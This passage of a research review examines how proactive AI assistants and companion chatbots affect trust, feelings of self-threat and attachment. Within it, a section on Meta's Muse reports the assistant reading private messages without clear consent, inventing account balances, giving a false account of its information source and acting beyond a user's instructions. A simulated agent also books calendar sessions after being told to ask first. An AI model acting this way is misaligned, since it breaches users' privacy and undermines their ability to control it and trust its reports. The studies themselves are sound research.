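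Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the design made the chatbot seem more human but left ratings of its competence and intelligence unchanged. That explanation fits the results for robots and ChatGPT, where agency and intelligence mattered. It also means the experiment does not refute the claim that perceived agency raises trust.

The effect on trust may also differ between countries. Brazilian participants said they trusted the chatbot more when it was more humanlike. Japanese participants said they trusted it less when it had the humanlike name and style without the warmth. These comparisons rest on about 100 people per version in each country, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

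Neither version contacted anyone first. Cochinescu proposed an experiment comparing an assistant that writes first with one that waits. It would test the argument directly if participants also rated the assistant's agency, competence and intentions and then decided whether to rely on it. The robot studies that varied initiative give the argument little support, since taking the initiative did not clearly make people trust VIVA or NAO more.

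### Whether people forgive a mind its mistakes

A proactive assistant will sometimes act wrongly, and its user must then decide whether to trust it again. Esterwood and Robert tested whether seeing a mind in a robot affects that decision. They recruited 400 Americans to check boxes with a robot in a virtual warehouse. Before starting, participants rated how capable the robot was of agency and of experience. The robot then fetched ten boxes. In four of the five groups, it got the third, sixth and ninth wrong, and after each error it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or was silent, depending on the group. In the fifth group, it made no errors. Participants rated their trust before and after each error.

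Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could feel. For each extra point of perceived experience, the change in trust was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology and 0.15 points more favourable after silence, though the figure for silence was not significantly different from zero. Promises worked no better on these people than on others. The researchers conclude that denials also worked better when people saw more experience in the robot, but the evidence for this is weaker because the slope for denials (0.32) was not significantly steeper than the slope for silence.

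Perceived agency made no detectable difference to how well any of these strategies worked. Esterwood and Robert suggest that an agent that seems to act intentionally may also seem more responsible for its errors. The driving experiment partly supports this. People blamed the self-driving car much more than the ordinary one (*d* = 1.29), even though another driver had caused the crash, but they blamed Iris somewhat less than the self-driving car without a name. So if taking initiative makes an assistant seem more like an agent without making it seem able to feel, people may blame it more for mistakes but be no more forgiving.

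The results for experience look inconsistent. People who saw more feeling in ChatGPT took less of its advice, but people who saw more feeling in a robot responded better to its apology. This could be because advice and apologies involve different parts of trust. Advice about population sizes depends on competence, which feelings don't improve, while an apology appeals to good intentions and means little if the machine can't feel sorry. This is a guess, because neither study measured the parts of trust separately. In both studies, the researchers also relied on people's existing beliefs about the machine's mind and did not vary them.

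The robot that denied its mistake had in fact picked the wrong box. Esterwood and Robert warn that an effective apology or denial can restore trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it.

### A mind of its own may have an agenda

Perceived agency could raise or lower trust in an assistant. It may make people more confident in the assistant's competence but less sure of its good intentions, since something that can form plans might form them for its own benefit or its maker's. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) ran nine studies with 3,300 people. Participants saw systems that operate without human direction as more competent, and systems whose interests match people's own as warmer, which includes being more trustworthy. Both judgements predicted whether participants cooperated with an AI in a game. Acting unasked may therefore help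 an assistant seem capable without showing users whose interests it serves.

It may even make her suspicious. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) asked 400 Americans to read about ShopWise, a fictional AI that recommends products in a shopping app. Some read that it needed instructions from users and others that it didn't. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about ShopWise, such as one claiming that governments or corporations use it to collect personal information in order to control society. Agreement averaged 3.74 out of 7 for the version that needed no instructions and 2.83 for the other, a medium-sized difference (*d* of about 0.6). Participants also saw the more independent version's interests as slightly less aligned with those of users (3.60 against 4.02).

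Suspicion also rose with a banking chatbot (3.13 against 2.59) and when the researchers repeated the shopping study in the United States and China (3.43 against 2.73). Perceived alignment fell less consistently. The drop was not significant for the banking chatbot, and in the last study it appeared among American but not Chinese participants. In the first two experiments, independence raised suspicion by a similar amount whether the text said the AI served its users or the company.

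Privacy may explain part of the effect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their description of independence involved possible invasions of privacy. An AI that personalises its answers without being told anything must get its information from another source. The result is therefore harder to attribute to agency, but it is more relevant to Ana, whose assistant learned about the clash by reading her colleague's email.

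*People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) studied phantom costs, the hidden drawbacks that people imagine when a particular offer seems too generous. 855 Americans read about a human or robot salesperson who offered them a used car worth $30,000 for either $29,900 or $5,000. The seller either set prices independently or had to negotiate them with a manager.

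Participants saw the independent sellers as more self-interested (*b* = 0.92 on a seven-point scale). But the text also called those sellers highly competent and the best at the dealership, so their skill, rather than their independence, may have made people wary. Participants saw the robot as less self-interested than the man, which reduced their suspicion. People may therefore be less suspicious of a machine, but this advantage could shrink as the machine comes to seem more independent. *Beyond the Machine* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes that an AI that is both very autonomous and very competent can seem domineering or manipulative.

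People were also suspicious of the car and of Steve. Ana could likewise think her assistant is harmless and still wonder what its maker gains from the four o'clock slot. In the month-long study of the chatbot Day, half the users sometimes felt that it had an agenda, but we can't tell from that alone whether they distrusted the chatbot or the people who built it.

The $5,000 price made people more suspicious than the $29,900 price did, but also more willing to buy, presumably because the bargain seemed worth the risk. Ana might likewise accept a convenient appointment despite being suspicious of the assistant, so the number of offers users accept is a poor measure of whether they think an assistant means well.

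## Why unasked help can lower trust

People were more suspicious of ShopWise's motives when they read that it needed no instructions. But people may refuse even help they believe is competent and well meant. Suppose Ana is drafting a budget report and her assistant writes, "The summary is hard to follow. Shall I rewrite it?" The offer could save her an hour, but it also implies that she is doing her job badly.

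Self-threat is the feeling that an offer of help casts doubt on one's competence or independence. Ana might also find the offer intrusive, because it broke her concentration or she didn't know the assistant was reading her drafts. These reactions need different remedies. Tactful wording could make the offer less insulting, but Ana would still mind the assistant reading her drafts.

### How an offer can imply failure

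The idea of self-threat comes from research on help between people. According to self-affirmation theory, which the psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988, people try to maintain a positive view of themselves. When help arrives unasked, someone else seems to have decided for Ana that she needs it. She can defend her self-image by refusing the help or by deciding that the assistant is less competent than she thought, even though it has made no mistake.

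*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) cites earlier work by Harari and others in which unrequested help from colleagues was especially threatening when the helper had higher status. The paper also points out that asking a colleague for help fits the ordinary exchange of favours. Ana can return a colleague's favour, but it is less clear how she could return one from her AI assistant.

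The message about the dentist should cause little self-threat, because Ana's colleague moved the meeting late at night and nobody would expect her to have noticed. An offer to rewrite her summary could cause more, because it concerns the quality of her own work.

### Two experiments on a client presentation

Harari and Amir tested these ideas in two vignette experiments with full-time workers in the United States. In the first, 761 people imagined preparing a client presentation. Some read that they asked for help, and others read that the helper wrote first, with a message that began "Hey, let me help you with this." The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor.

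The second experiment, with 571 people, used a fictional PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. The add-on either waited for a request, offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed, or said it had already used the person's data to draft a presentation.

Participants rated self-threat with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence." They also rated how willing they were to accept the help, how likely they were to use the technology in future, and how much it would improve their performance. The table gives the averages.

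| Helper and behaviour | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Future use | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague, asked | 1.83 | 6.24 | 80.5 | 5.79 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 | 72.5 | 5.44 |
| ChatGPT, asked | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66.1 | 5.31 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57.2 | 5.08 |
| PPointAI, asked | 2.47 | 5.38 | 58.7 | 5.52 |
| PPointAI, offers | 2.93 | 4.88 | 51.5 | 5.27 |
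| PPointAI, acts | 2.84 | 5.08 | 55.6 | 5.38 |

Unasked help from AI threatened people significantly more than requested help in both experiments, but the effects were small. The published averages and standard deviations give a *d* of about 0.24 for ChatGPT, 0.35 for PPointAI's offer and 0.29 for its finished draft. Average self-threat stayed below 3 in every group, so the typical participant did not feel very threatened. In ChatGPT's case, unasked help lowered willingness to accept the help (*d* of about 0.34) slightly more than it raised self-threat.

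Whether PPointAI offered or acted made no detectable difference (*p* = .52). This is surprising, since an offer leaves the decision to the user. Harari and Amir suggest that help is threatening mainly because it is unrequested, whatever form it takes. But the version that acted had also done something useful, while the version that offered still needed the user to upload the data. The draft PPointAI made without permission was also easy to ignore and left the user's own presentation unchanged, so it was closer to an offer than moving Ana's appointment would be.

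People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept help, less likely to expect to use the technology and less confident that it would improve their performance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that self-threat accounts for about a quarter of the fall in willingness with ChatGPT and about half with PPointAI. These shares may be overestimates, because participants rated threat and willingness in the same questionnaire. Someone who found the message annoying might have reported high threat and low willingness for that reason alone.

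The vignettes also differed in whether they implied that the participant needed help. Participants who read that they had asked for help knew that they wanted it, while the others might have imagined that the presentation was going well. To separate initiative from need, an experimenter could tell everyone that they were stuck and vary who started the conversation.

Neither experiment measured trust directly, but expected performance is close to confidence in the assistant's competence, and willingness to accept help is close to an intention to rely on the assistant. The results therefore show one way initiative could lower trust, but they don't show that it did.

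Unasked offers of help from Taylor and ChatGPT did not differ significantly in how threatening people found them. If such offers were threatening mainly because another mind seemed to be judging the recipient, Taylor's should have been more threatening. Offering help instead of waiting to be asked did raise self-threat more for Taylor, but this was because people found it less threatening to ask Taylor for help than to ask ChatGPT. Making an assistant seem more mechanical might therefore do little to make its offers less threatening.

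### When the task matters to identity

Three other experiments, by an overlapping group of researchers, examined who feels threatened and when. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports a vignette experiment with 135 people. Proactive help made participants feel more threatened and therefore less willing to accept it. The increase in threat was greater when the task mattered to how people saw themselves. A novelist, for example, might mind unrequested edits to a chapter more than unrequested help with a tax return.

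In *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) studied 199 software developers and tasks central to their profession. Unasked help from an AI agent threatened developers only if the agent was more competent than they were.

People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice, but the developers' results suggest that help from a more capable assistant can also be harder to accept when it offers that help unasked. A developer might be confident that an agent's code is right and reject it for that reason. Coding agents have improved greatly since 2023, so more developers may now find their offers threatening. Alternatively, developers may have stopped judging themselves by the code they write unaided.

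In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (2025), another vignette experiment, proactive help lowered people's competence-based self-esteem (how they felt about their own abilities) more than reactive help did, which made them less satisfied with the system. Self-esteem fell more among people who knew more about AI. Similarly, in the escape-room study, people who knew robots responded less favorably to the proactive NICO. Perhaps such people regard working with machines as one of their skills, but neither study tested that explanation.

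### A tutor that speaks first

Real users can respond quite differently. At the Technical University of Munich, Otmani and colleagues had 81 people watch a 14-minute video to learn Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. An AI mentor either waited for questions or started short exchanges, usually when a new chapter of the video began. The mentor adapted these exchanges to the learner's score on an earlier test and to actions such as rewinding, and didn't start one if the learner had just been talking to it.

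TUM's *Should AI Ask First?* (2026) reports that learners exchanged an average of 10.5 messages with the proactive mentor and 2.9 with the reactive one. In the proactive group, 8 per cent of learners never interacted with the mentor, compared with 32 per cent in the reactive group. Some increase was inevitable, because people tend to answer when asked a question. But learners with the proactive mentor also accepted more help, attempted more answers and discussed more topics.

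Learners accepted more help from the proactive mentor, but they did not learn significantly more and felt they had less choice and control. The summary does not list trust among the measures, so the study can't show whether the extra interaction raised or lowered their trust in the mentor.

Milder forms of initiative may also do little harm to trust. Matthias Kraus and colleagues study levels of proactive dialogue, which range from waiting for a request to notifying, suggesting and finally intervening. As with the tutoring robot NAO, intervening seems to pose the main risk to trust.

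Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict with Harari and Amir's finding that acting was no worse than offering. PPointAI attached a draft, whereas NAO selected the student's answer. The experiments also measured different reactions. An unrequested action could cast no more doubt on a user's competence than an offer does, yet be the only one that makes the user wonder what the assistant will do next.

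An assistant that reads people's emotions to judge when help is welcome may misread them. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 held two conversations with a humanoid robot. The robot chose its words to evoke a particular emotion, such as surprise or disgust, without naming it. It could evoke specific emotions, but badly judged initiative sometimes made people disengage and made the robot seem artificial.

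Participants often looked serious even when they reported positive feelings, so analyzing their words was more reliable than analyzing their faces. An assistant watching through a camera might therefore mistake concentration for difficulty and offer help to someone who was doing well. The study did not include a robot that waited for people to speak, so it can't show whether taking the initiative was better or worse than waiting.

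### Why the results differ

The difference between the tutor and the vignettes may come partly from what people had at stake. A learner watching a video about Bayes' theorem has little reason to be embarrassed about not understanding it, while a consultant is supposed to know how to prepare a client presentation. The same person might therefore welcome a prompt in a class but resent it at work.

Timing probably matters as well. The tutor mostly spoke at natural breaks, while the messages from ChatGPT and PPointAI popped up as people were working. Harari and Amir also cite a 2018 study of a stress-management system in which people welcomed unrequested prompts only when these were carefully timed and personalised.

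The clearest evidence on timing comes from another part of the study by Oh and colleagues. Thirty people judged what an assistant should do in various scenarios. They accepted help in only 27 per cent of cases when it was correct but competed with the user's current work, and in 98 per cent when it was prepared while the user was inactive, even though it would need correcting the next morning. When immediate help required only ten minutes of review and caused no conflict over computing power or deadlines, 64 per cent still preferred the assistant to do the work later. So unasked help can save the user effort and still be unwelcome if the user has to deal with the result immediately.

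Vignettes could overstate or understate the self-threat people feel when they use a real system. They could overstate it because readers may feel insulted by an offer of help without getting the benefit of the help. They could understate it because readers see only one message, whereas Ana might shrug off the first remark about her writing and be furious by the twentieth. The session with the tutor was too short to show this buildup, and its participants had agreed to join a study. In a 2016 field study of workplace AI, which Harari and Amir also cite, people often left proactive help unused.

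### Muse and a writer's private messages

People can react badly to unasked help for reasons other than self-threat. In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse then sent him a notification suggesting the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday.

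Aten's complaint was about privacy, although offering a columnist an idea for a column might also cause self-threat. He wrote that he "never gave it permission to read my messages" and remembered explicitly refusing. The suggestion was relevant and arrived moments after the conversation, which made it clearer that Muse had somehow seen the messages. When help is intrusive, making it more relevant and timely can therefore provoke a worse reaction.

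Meta's vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, disputed the story, saying the company did not believe Muse had read the messages without Aten's consent. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), a software developer, tested part of this claim by writing code that tried to open the Messages app's database on a Mac. The operating system blocked it because the program lacked Full Disk Access permission. Trying to get in through another program triggered a request for approval, which Reece thought Aten would have noticed.

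Reece was therefore fairly confident that Muse does not read this database without permission, but could not find out what had happened on Aten's computer. Muse had first told Aten that it had read his notifications, but Reece says Muse made this up.

Muse may not have needed the database. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes similar complaints by Meta employees in November. One said that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had not given it access to other apps. Constantin's *An extreme privacy violation* (2026) explains that Reuters reproduced the Signal access with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On an Android phone, Muse read messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and tools meant for people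 with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

Ma (2026) reports in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* that Meta responded that Android users must opt in to notification access, and that Mac users must approve the other tools and then confirm this in their settings. But one employee found that Muse had notification access on Android by default. Meta says its staff use different versions of Muse from the public.

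Aten may have approved such a tool without realising that it exposed his messages. If so, Meta's claim that Muse had permission and Aten's claim that he never knowingly gave it could both be true. Permission systems may therefore not prevent a sense of intrusion. Axios describes a separate system, Sentinel, that allows Muse's proposed actions, blocks them or sends them to the user for approval. Sentinel can check which permissions a user has granted, but the user will judge a message by what they remember agreeing to.

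Other unprompted messages may have contained no private information. During a chat about the weather for fishing, Muse told one employee the supposed balances of two bank accounts. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team explained that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to be inventing messages in response, often about money or security. Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said it had fixed many of the hallucinations. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the details or shown people someone else's data, either of which would alarm the person reading the message.

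### Distrust of the assistant and of its maker

It is hard to know whether people who read about Aten lost trust in Muse or just had their opinion of Meta confirmed. Reece argues that most people don't trust Meta, citing the unsupported belief that Instagram listens through phone microphones to choose advertisements. Reece thinks technical evidence won't reassure people, given the company's history of privacy violations.

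If Muse gives a false explanation of where its information came from, people have reason to distrust it, whoever made it. Meta's record is also a reason to worry about what the company might do with the information, even if Muse works perfectly. A software update could fix the first problem without affecting the second. Someone who distrusts Meta may also interpret an innocent error by Muse as spying.

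An experimenter could separate these effects by showing people the same notification under different companies' names and asking separately about the assistant's competence and the maker's intentions. Harari and Amir used a well-known product in one experiment and an invented one in the other, but they did not ask about the makers, and the vignettes also differed in other ways.

Despite bad publicity, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by late November, according to Ma. Many of them may never have heard of Aten, and others may use the app despite their doubts, so download figures don't show how many people trust it.

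### A week of correct but unwelcome actions

In Aten's case, nobody can separate the effects of the unprompted message, the apparent snooping, the false explanation and Meta's reputation. Similarly, in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard said it agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. His trust could have fallen because Muse exceeded its instructions or because it did the job badly. Oh and colleagues kept the results correct and varied only whether the agent went further than its user wanted, so poor work could not explain a loss of trust in their study.

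The participants, students and professionals familiar with AI agents, read logs of a simulated week in another person's life. In one scenario, the user was taking a language class and had told the agent to always ask before adding a review session or reminder to the calendar. On the second day, the agent proposed a 15-minute session and added it after the user approved. On the third day, the user repeated the instruction. On the fourth day, the agent added another session without asking and reported what it had done. The user was free at that time, and the entries were correct.

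Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the second, fourth and seventh days. On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes overstepped them, and rose by 1.27 points when an agent that had overstepped went back to respecting them. In the sequence with a single overstep in the middle, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated the agent's final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness, so their trust was still lower because of what it had done earlier in the week.

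It may be quite reasonable for people to stay wary after an agent oversteps once. The overstep shows that the agent can ignore an instruction, and a few days of good behaviour don't prove that it won't happen again. In separate comparisons between agents whose work was equally good, 88 per cent of participants' choices went to the one that respected the user's wishes.

The agent that respected the user's wishes was also proactive, since it found the free slot and suggested the session without being asked. Ana could therefore be happy with an assistant that offers her the four o'clock appointment whenever a meeting clashes, but lose trust in it the first time it books the slot after she has told it to ask. However, participants were judging how the agent handled somebody else's calendar, and they didn't benefit from the session themselves. They might have been more forgiving if the agent had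 arranged a session they had forgotten, or angrier if the calendar had been their own.

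## Companion apps and attachment to an AI that writes first

Ana judges unrequested messages about her calendar mainly by whether they are useful. Her father, Luis, lives alone and uses a companion app, a chatbot made mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. On Monday he tells it that he has a hospital scan the next day, and on Tuesday evening it writes, "How did it go?" The message saves him no work, but it may please him more than anything Ana's assistant has sent her. After months of such messages, he may miss the app badly when it is down.

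### What counts as attachment

Missing someone is one of the usual markers of attachment, a lasting emotional bond with someone or something that provides comfort and security. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists four markers. People try to stay close to whoever they are attached to, suffer when separated from them, turn to them for comfort when upset, and draw confidence from them to get on with the rest of life. Luis shows all four if he opens the app every evening, mopes when it is down, goes to it first with bad news, and joins a walking group because it encouraged him.

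De Freitas finds some evidence of each among users of companion apps. Replika users said they felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. The evidence that companions give people confidence elsewhere in life is the most tentative. De Freitas co-wrote several of the studies. Their participants had chosen Replika and kept using it, so the results don't show how readily other people become attached.

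Attachment differs from trust. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with AI companions, distinguishes between seeking comfort from an AI and treating its personal advice as credible. Luis might look forward to his evening message and still ask a doctor rather than the app what the scan means. Ana might trust her assistant with every appointment and feel nothing when she replaces it.

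People can become attached to an object without believing it has a mind. A child who can't sleep without a particular blanket needn't think the blanket loves them back. So a study that finds attachment to a companion app hasn't shown that users think the app can feel, and researchers need to ask about that separately.

### Why "how did it go?" can read as care

*A Life of Its Own* (2026) compared how assistants and companions decide when to contact users. The assistants needed a useful reason to send a message, but the companions could write without a task. Affection and the company's wish to bring the user back are among the few explanations for a message that has no task.

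The message to Luis also looks like something a friend would send. A friend who asked about the scan on Tuesday evening would have had to remember it, think of him at the right moment and make the effort to write. That effort makes the question a sign of caring. An app can store a date and send the same words to a million people with almost no effort. If the app had asked only after Luis opened it, he might have been just as pleased that it remembered. Writing first also suggests that the app was thinking about him in the meantime.

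In *Context-Aware Intelligent Chatbot Framework Leveraging Mobile Sensing* (2025), a chatbot used phone sensors to work out what people were doing. One participant got a message asking about her day just as she left the lab, and called it "eerily timely and actually comforting". Another said the chatbot felt like a friend who pays attention. We can't tell from these interviews how the same people would have felt about a chatbot that waited for them to write first. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) also lacks this comparison, because its agent opened a conversation with every participant each morning and evening for two weeks, at times they had chosen.

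No experiment seems to have isolated messages of this kind completely. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came closest in *ComPeer*, which gave 24 stressed students in China a supportive chatbot on the messaging app QQ for a week. Half used a version that only replied, and the other half used ComPeer, which had the same language model and the same memory of past chats but also wrote first. After each conversation, it picked out events the student had mentioned, such as an exam, and chose a time later that day to bring them up. At midnight it reviewed the day's chats and planned messages for the next day. If a student ignored a message, ComPeer sent no more for three hours.

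Each evening the students rated eleven statements from 1 to 7. Students who used ComPeer agreed more that the chatbot cared about them (5.71 against 4.95, *p* = .025), a gap of nearly one standard deviation. The groups did not differ significantly on whether the chatbot kept them company, whether chatting had deepened their relationship with it, or whether they would turn to it in trouble. So the unprompted messages may have made the chatbot seem more caring without making students more attached to it, at least within a week.

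This evidence is weak because one significant difference among eleven could easily be due to chance, and this one would not survive a standard correction for the number of comparisons. Unlike the reactive version, ComPeer also reviewed what it had learned about each student, so its messages may have seemed caring because they were better informed. The gap also tended to narrow over the week, as students with the reactive chatbot felt more cared for while ratings of ComPeer hardly changed. Perhaps a chatbot that writes first only makes people feel cared for sooner than a good reactive one would.

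ComPeer sometimes shared news of its invented life as a student and sometimes asked how the user was. Students were more satisfied with the messages that asked about them. "How did it go?" may work better than "I had a lovely lunch today", even though only the second implies that ComPeer has experiences. None of the eleven statements was about thoughts or feelings in general, and a student who agreed that ComPeer was caring may have meant only that its messages were kind.

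### Three weeks with Replika

Most evidence on companion apps concerns the effects of talking to one regularly, regardless of who starts the conversation. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished were split almost equally between the two activities. Random assignment avoids self-selection, the main weakness of surveys of people who sought out Replika.

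On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated to what extent Replika or the games could feel, plan and be conscious, and how humanlike they seemed. Guingrich and Graziano averaged these ratings into an anthropomorphism score. They did not report whether the average rose or fell, so the trial can't show whether Replika seemed more or less humanlike as people kept using it.

The study does show who anthropomorphised Replika most. On the first day, before they knew which activity they would get, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. Those who wanted these things more later saw Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). In an exploratory analysis of 29 personal characteristics, people who already credited AI with agency and people who viewed it more favourably also anthropomorphised Replika more. Yan and colleagues' simulations suggested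 that the user's character matters a great deal, but this study provides better evidence because its participants were real people.

On average, three weeks with Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health (how satisfied people were with their relationships and social lives) or how participants thought the activity had affected their dealings with others. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group did on day 7 (1.95 versus 1.46 out of 5) and day 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

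People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had affected their relationships with friends and family (a correlation of 0.52), usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to anthropomorphise a chatbot, which makes chatting with it affect their social lives. But they did not vary how humanlike Replika seemed, and anthropomorphism did not predict scores on the longer questionnaire about social health. The correlation also appeared, more weakly, among the people playing word games (0.33). Word games are unlikely to affect friendships much, so some participants may simply have given high ratings to everything.

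Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey (22 per cent) had continued using it, compared with 40 of 65 word-game players (62 per cent). Three weeks' use evidently didn't usually produce strong attachment. But the researchers had sent participants reminders and paid bonuses for regular use, so the follow-up doesn't show whether messages from Replika would have kept more people using it.

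### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Replika differs from a word game in many ways, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed one tendency in a single language model, Llama-3.1-70B. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model more relationship-seeking when added to its internal activity and less so when subtracted. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have experiences, discloses more about itself over time and shows interest in the user. The researchers made five versions by multiplying the vector by amounts from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's usual behaviour) to +1 (intensely warm).

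They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions, and each talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional matters and others politics. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones after repeated use, in points on 100-point scales.

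| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI or wanting to discuss problems with it | +2.7 |
| Helpfulness of the AI | +0.2 (not significant) |
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

People became more attached to the relationship-seeking models but did not find them more helpful. They relied on these models only slightly more, and the reliance questions covered wanting to discuss problems as well as acting on advice. A warm manner therefore seems to affect attachment much more than confidence in an AI's competence. This fits the finding by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues that a humanlike style did not change trust.

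The last two rows show that talking to a relationship-seeking model made AI seem considerably more conscious, but had less than half as much effect on the belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings. Most participants still did not hold that belief. A single conversation had no detectable effect on it, so repeated contact may matter, although the people who had only one conversation answered a month later.

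More warmth did not always mean more attachment. Sadness at the end of conversations peaked with the moderately relationship-seeking version, at about +0.5 on Kirk and colleagues' scale, and was lower with the most intense one. But belief that AI really is conscious kept rising as the chatbot became more relationship-seeking, which suggests that attachment does not simply follow from seeing a mind in the AI. An effusive chatbot may persuade some people that it has feelings while making them enjoy its company less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would score 0.28, which is already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

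Over the month, attachment grew while enjoyment faded. Participants initially found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, mainly because of a jump in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person follows this pattern.

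At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye, and 44 per cent did. They had reported much more sadness at the end of conversations than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9). Some may only have been polite, like the students who gave kind evaluations to Nass's computers. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation. Politeness alone wouldn't explain that difference, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter study. The relationship-seeking models as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the others, partly because people also said goodbye to the coldest model fairly often.

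The experiment varied how the model talked, not whether it wrote first. Some of the features it varied, such as expressing emotion or asking about the user's life, could easily appear in an unprompted message. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that if Luis's app wrote "I've been worrying about you all day", the wording could affect how conscious the app seemed to him. The results don't show what effect the same words would have if he had started the conversation.

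### Whether people want a companion with a mind

If companionship depends on seeing a mind in the AI, people who are told it has one should rate it as a better companion. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tested this on 46 people they met at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Half read that Jackie, a Replika chatbot, was thoughtful and warm, with a "deep mind and emotion". The others read that Jackie was a program that drew on a database and simulated social behaviour without having a mind or emotion. Everyone then chatted with the same Jackie for 15 minutes and rated its potential as a companion.

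People who had read about Jackie described as having a mind gave higher ratings for connection, the sense of being in step with a companion that cares (*p* = .04, a medium-sized effect). Their ratings for whether Jackie could inspire or improve them were not significantly higher. Both groups were sceptical, with average connection ratings well below the middle of the scale.

Participants' prior beliefs about AI showed a similar split. Those who thought AI could feel saw more potential for connection with Jackie, and those who thought it could plan and think saw more potential for self-improvement. This resembles the economic games in which people were more generous to robots when they perceived experience in them and trusted them more when they perceived agency. If initiative makes Luis's app seem to plan ahead but not to feel, he may find it more inspiring but feel no closer to it.

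The study is too small to establish any of this. Each group had 23 people, only two participants overall regularly used an AI companion, and it isn't clear that the descriptions changed what people believed about Jackie. Fifteen minutes is also hardly long enough to become attached to an AI, though it is long enough to become curious about one. Banks and Li still worry that the reminders some laws require, which tell users they are talking to an AI, could spoil companionship that does people good.

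Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, 110 of whom also talked to a plain study chatbot once a week for a month. How much agency users saw in an AI was among the strongest predictors of its psychological impact, including how intense the relationship was and how attached they felt. By the third week, participants' views of the study chatbot were coming to resemble their views of their own companions. People may carry an idea of what an AI companion is from one product to the next. If so, someone used to a companion app could see more of a mind in a new assistant than Ana does. But the survey can't show whether seeing agency causes attachment, because people may also come to see more agency in a chatbot they are fond of.

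### Loneliness as a motive and an outcome

Rainie and Husser's survey was consistent with the idea that wanting company leads people to see minds in machines. *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs's series of eleven experiments, found more specifically that loneliness predicted crediting language models with more experience (the capacity to feel) but not with more agency. The link depended on how much people had used such models before. This fits Waytz and Young's proposal that people who want company attend to a thing's capacity to feel.

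In the Replika trial, however, loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism (a correlation of 0.03), although wanting company did. Banks and Li also found that loneliness made almost no difference to the link between seeing a mind in Jackie and seeing Jackie as a companion. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that loneliness and wanting company are different states. People who have been lonely for years may distrust others and stop looking for company, while someone with plenty of friends may badly want to talk on a particular evening. If so, timing would matter, and a message that reaches Luis on the evening after his scan might seem more caring than the same message on a day he has spent with Ana.

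Loneliness also leads people to start using chatbots. Fortune (2025) describes an older woman, Brenda Lam, who has family and friends nearby but finds a chatbot "a bit like a replacement" when her friends aren't free. The article cites a University of Michigan poll in which 37 per cent of older adults had felt a lack of companionship.

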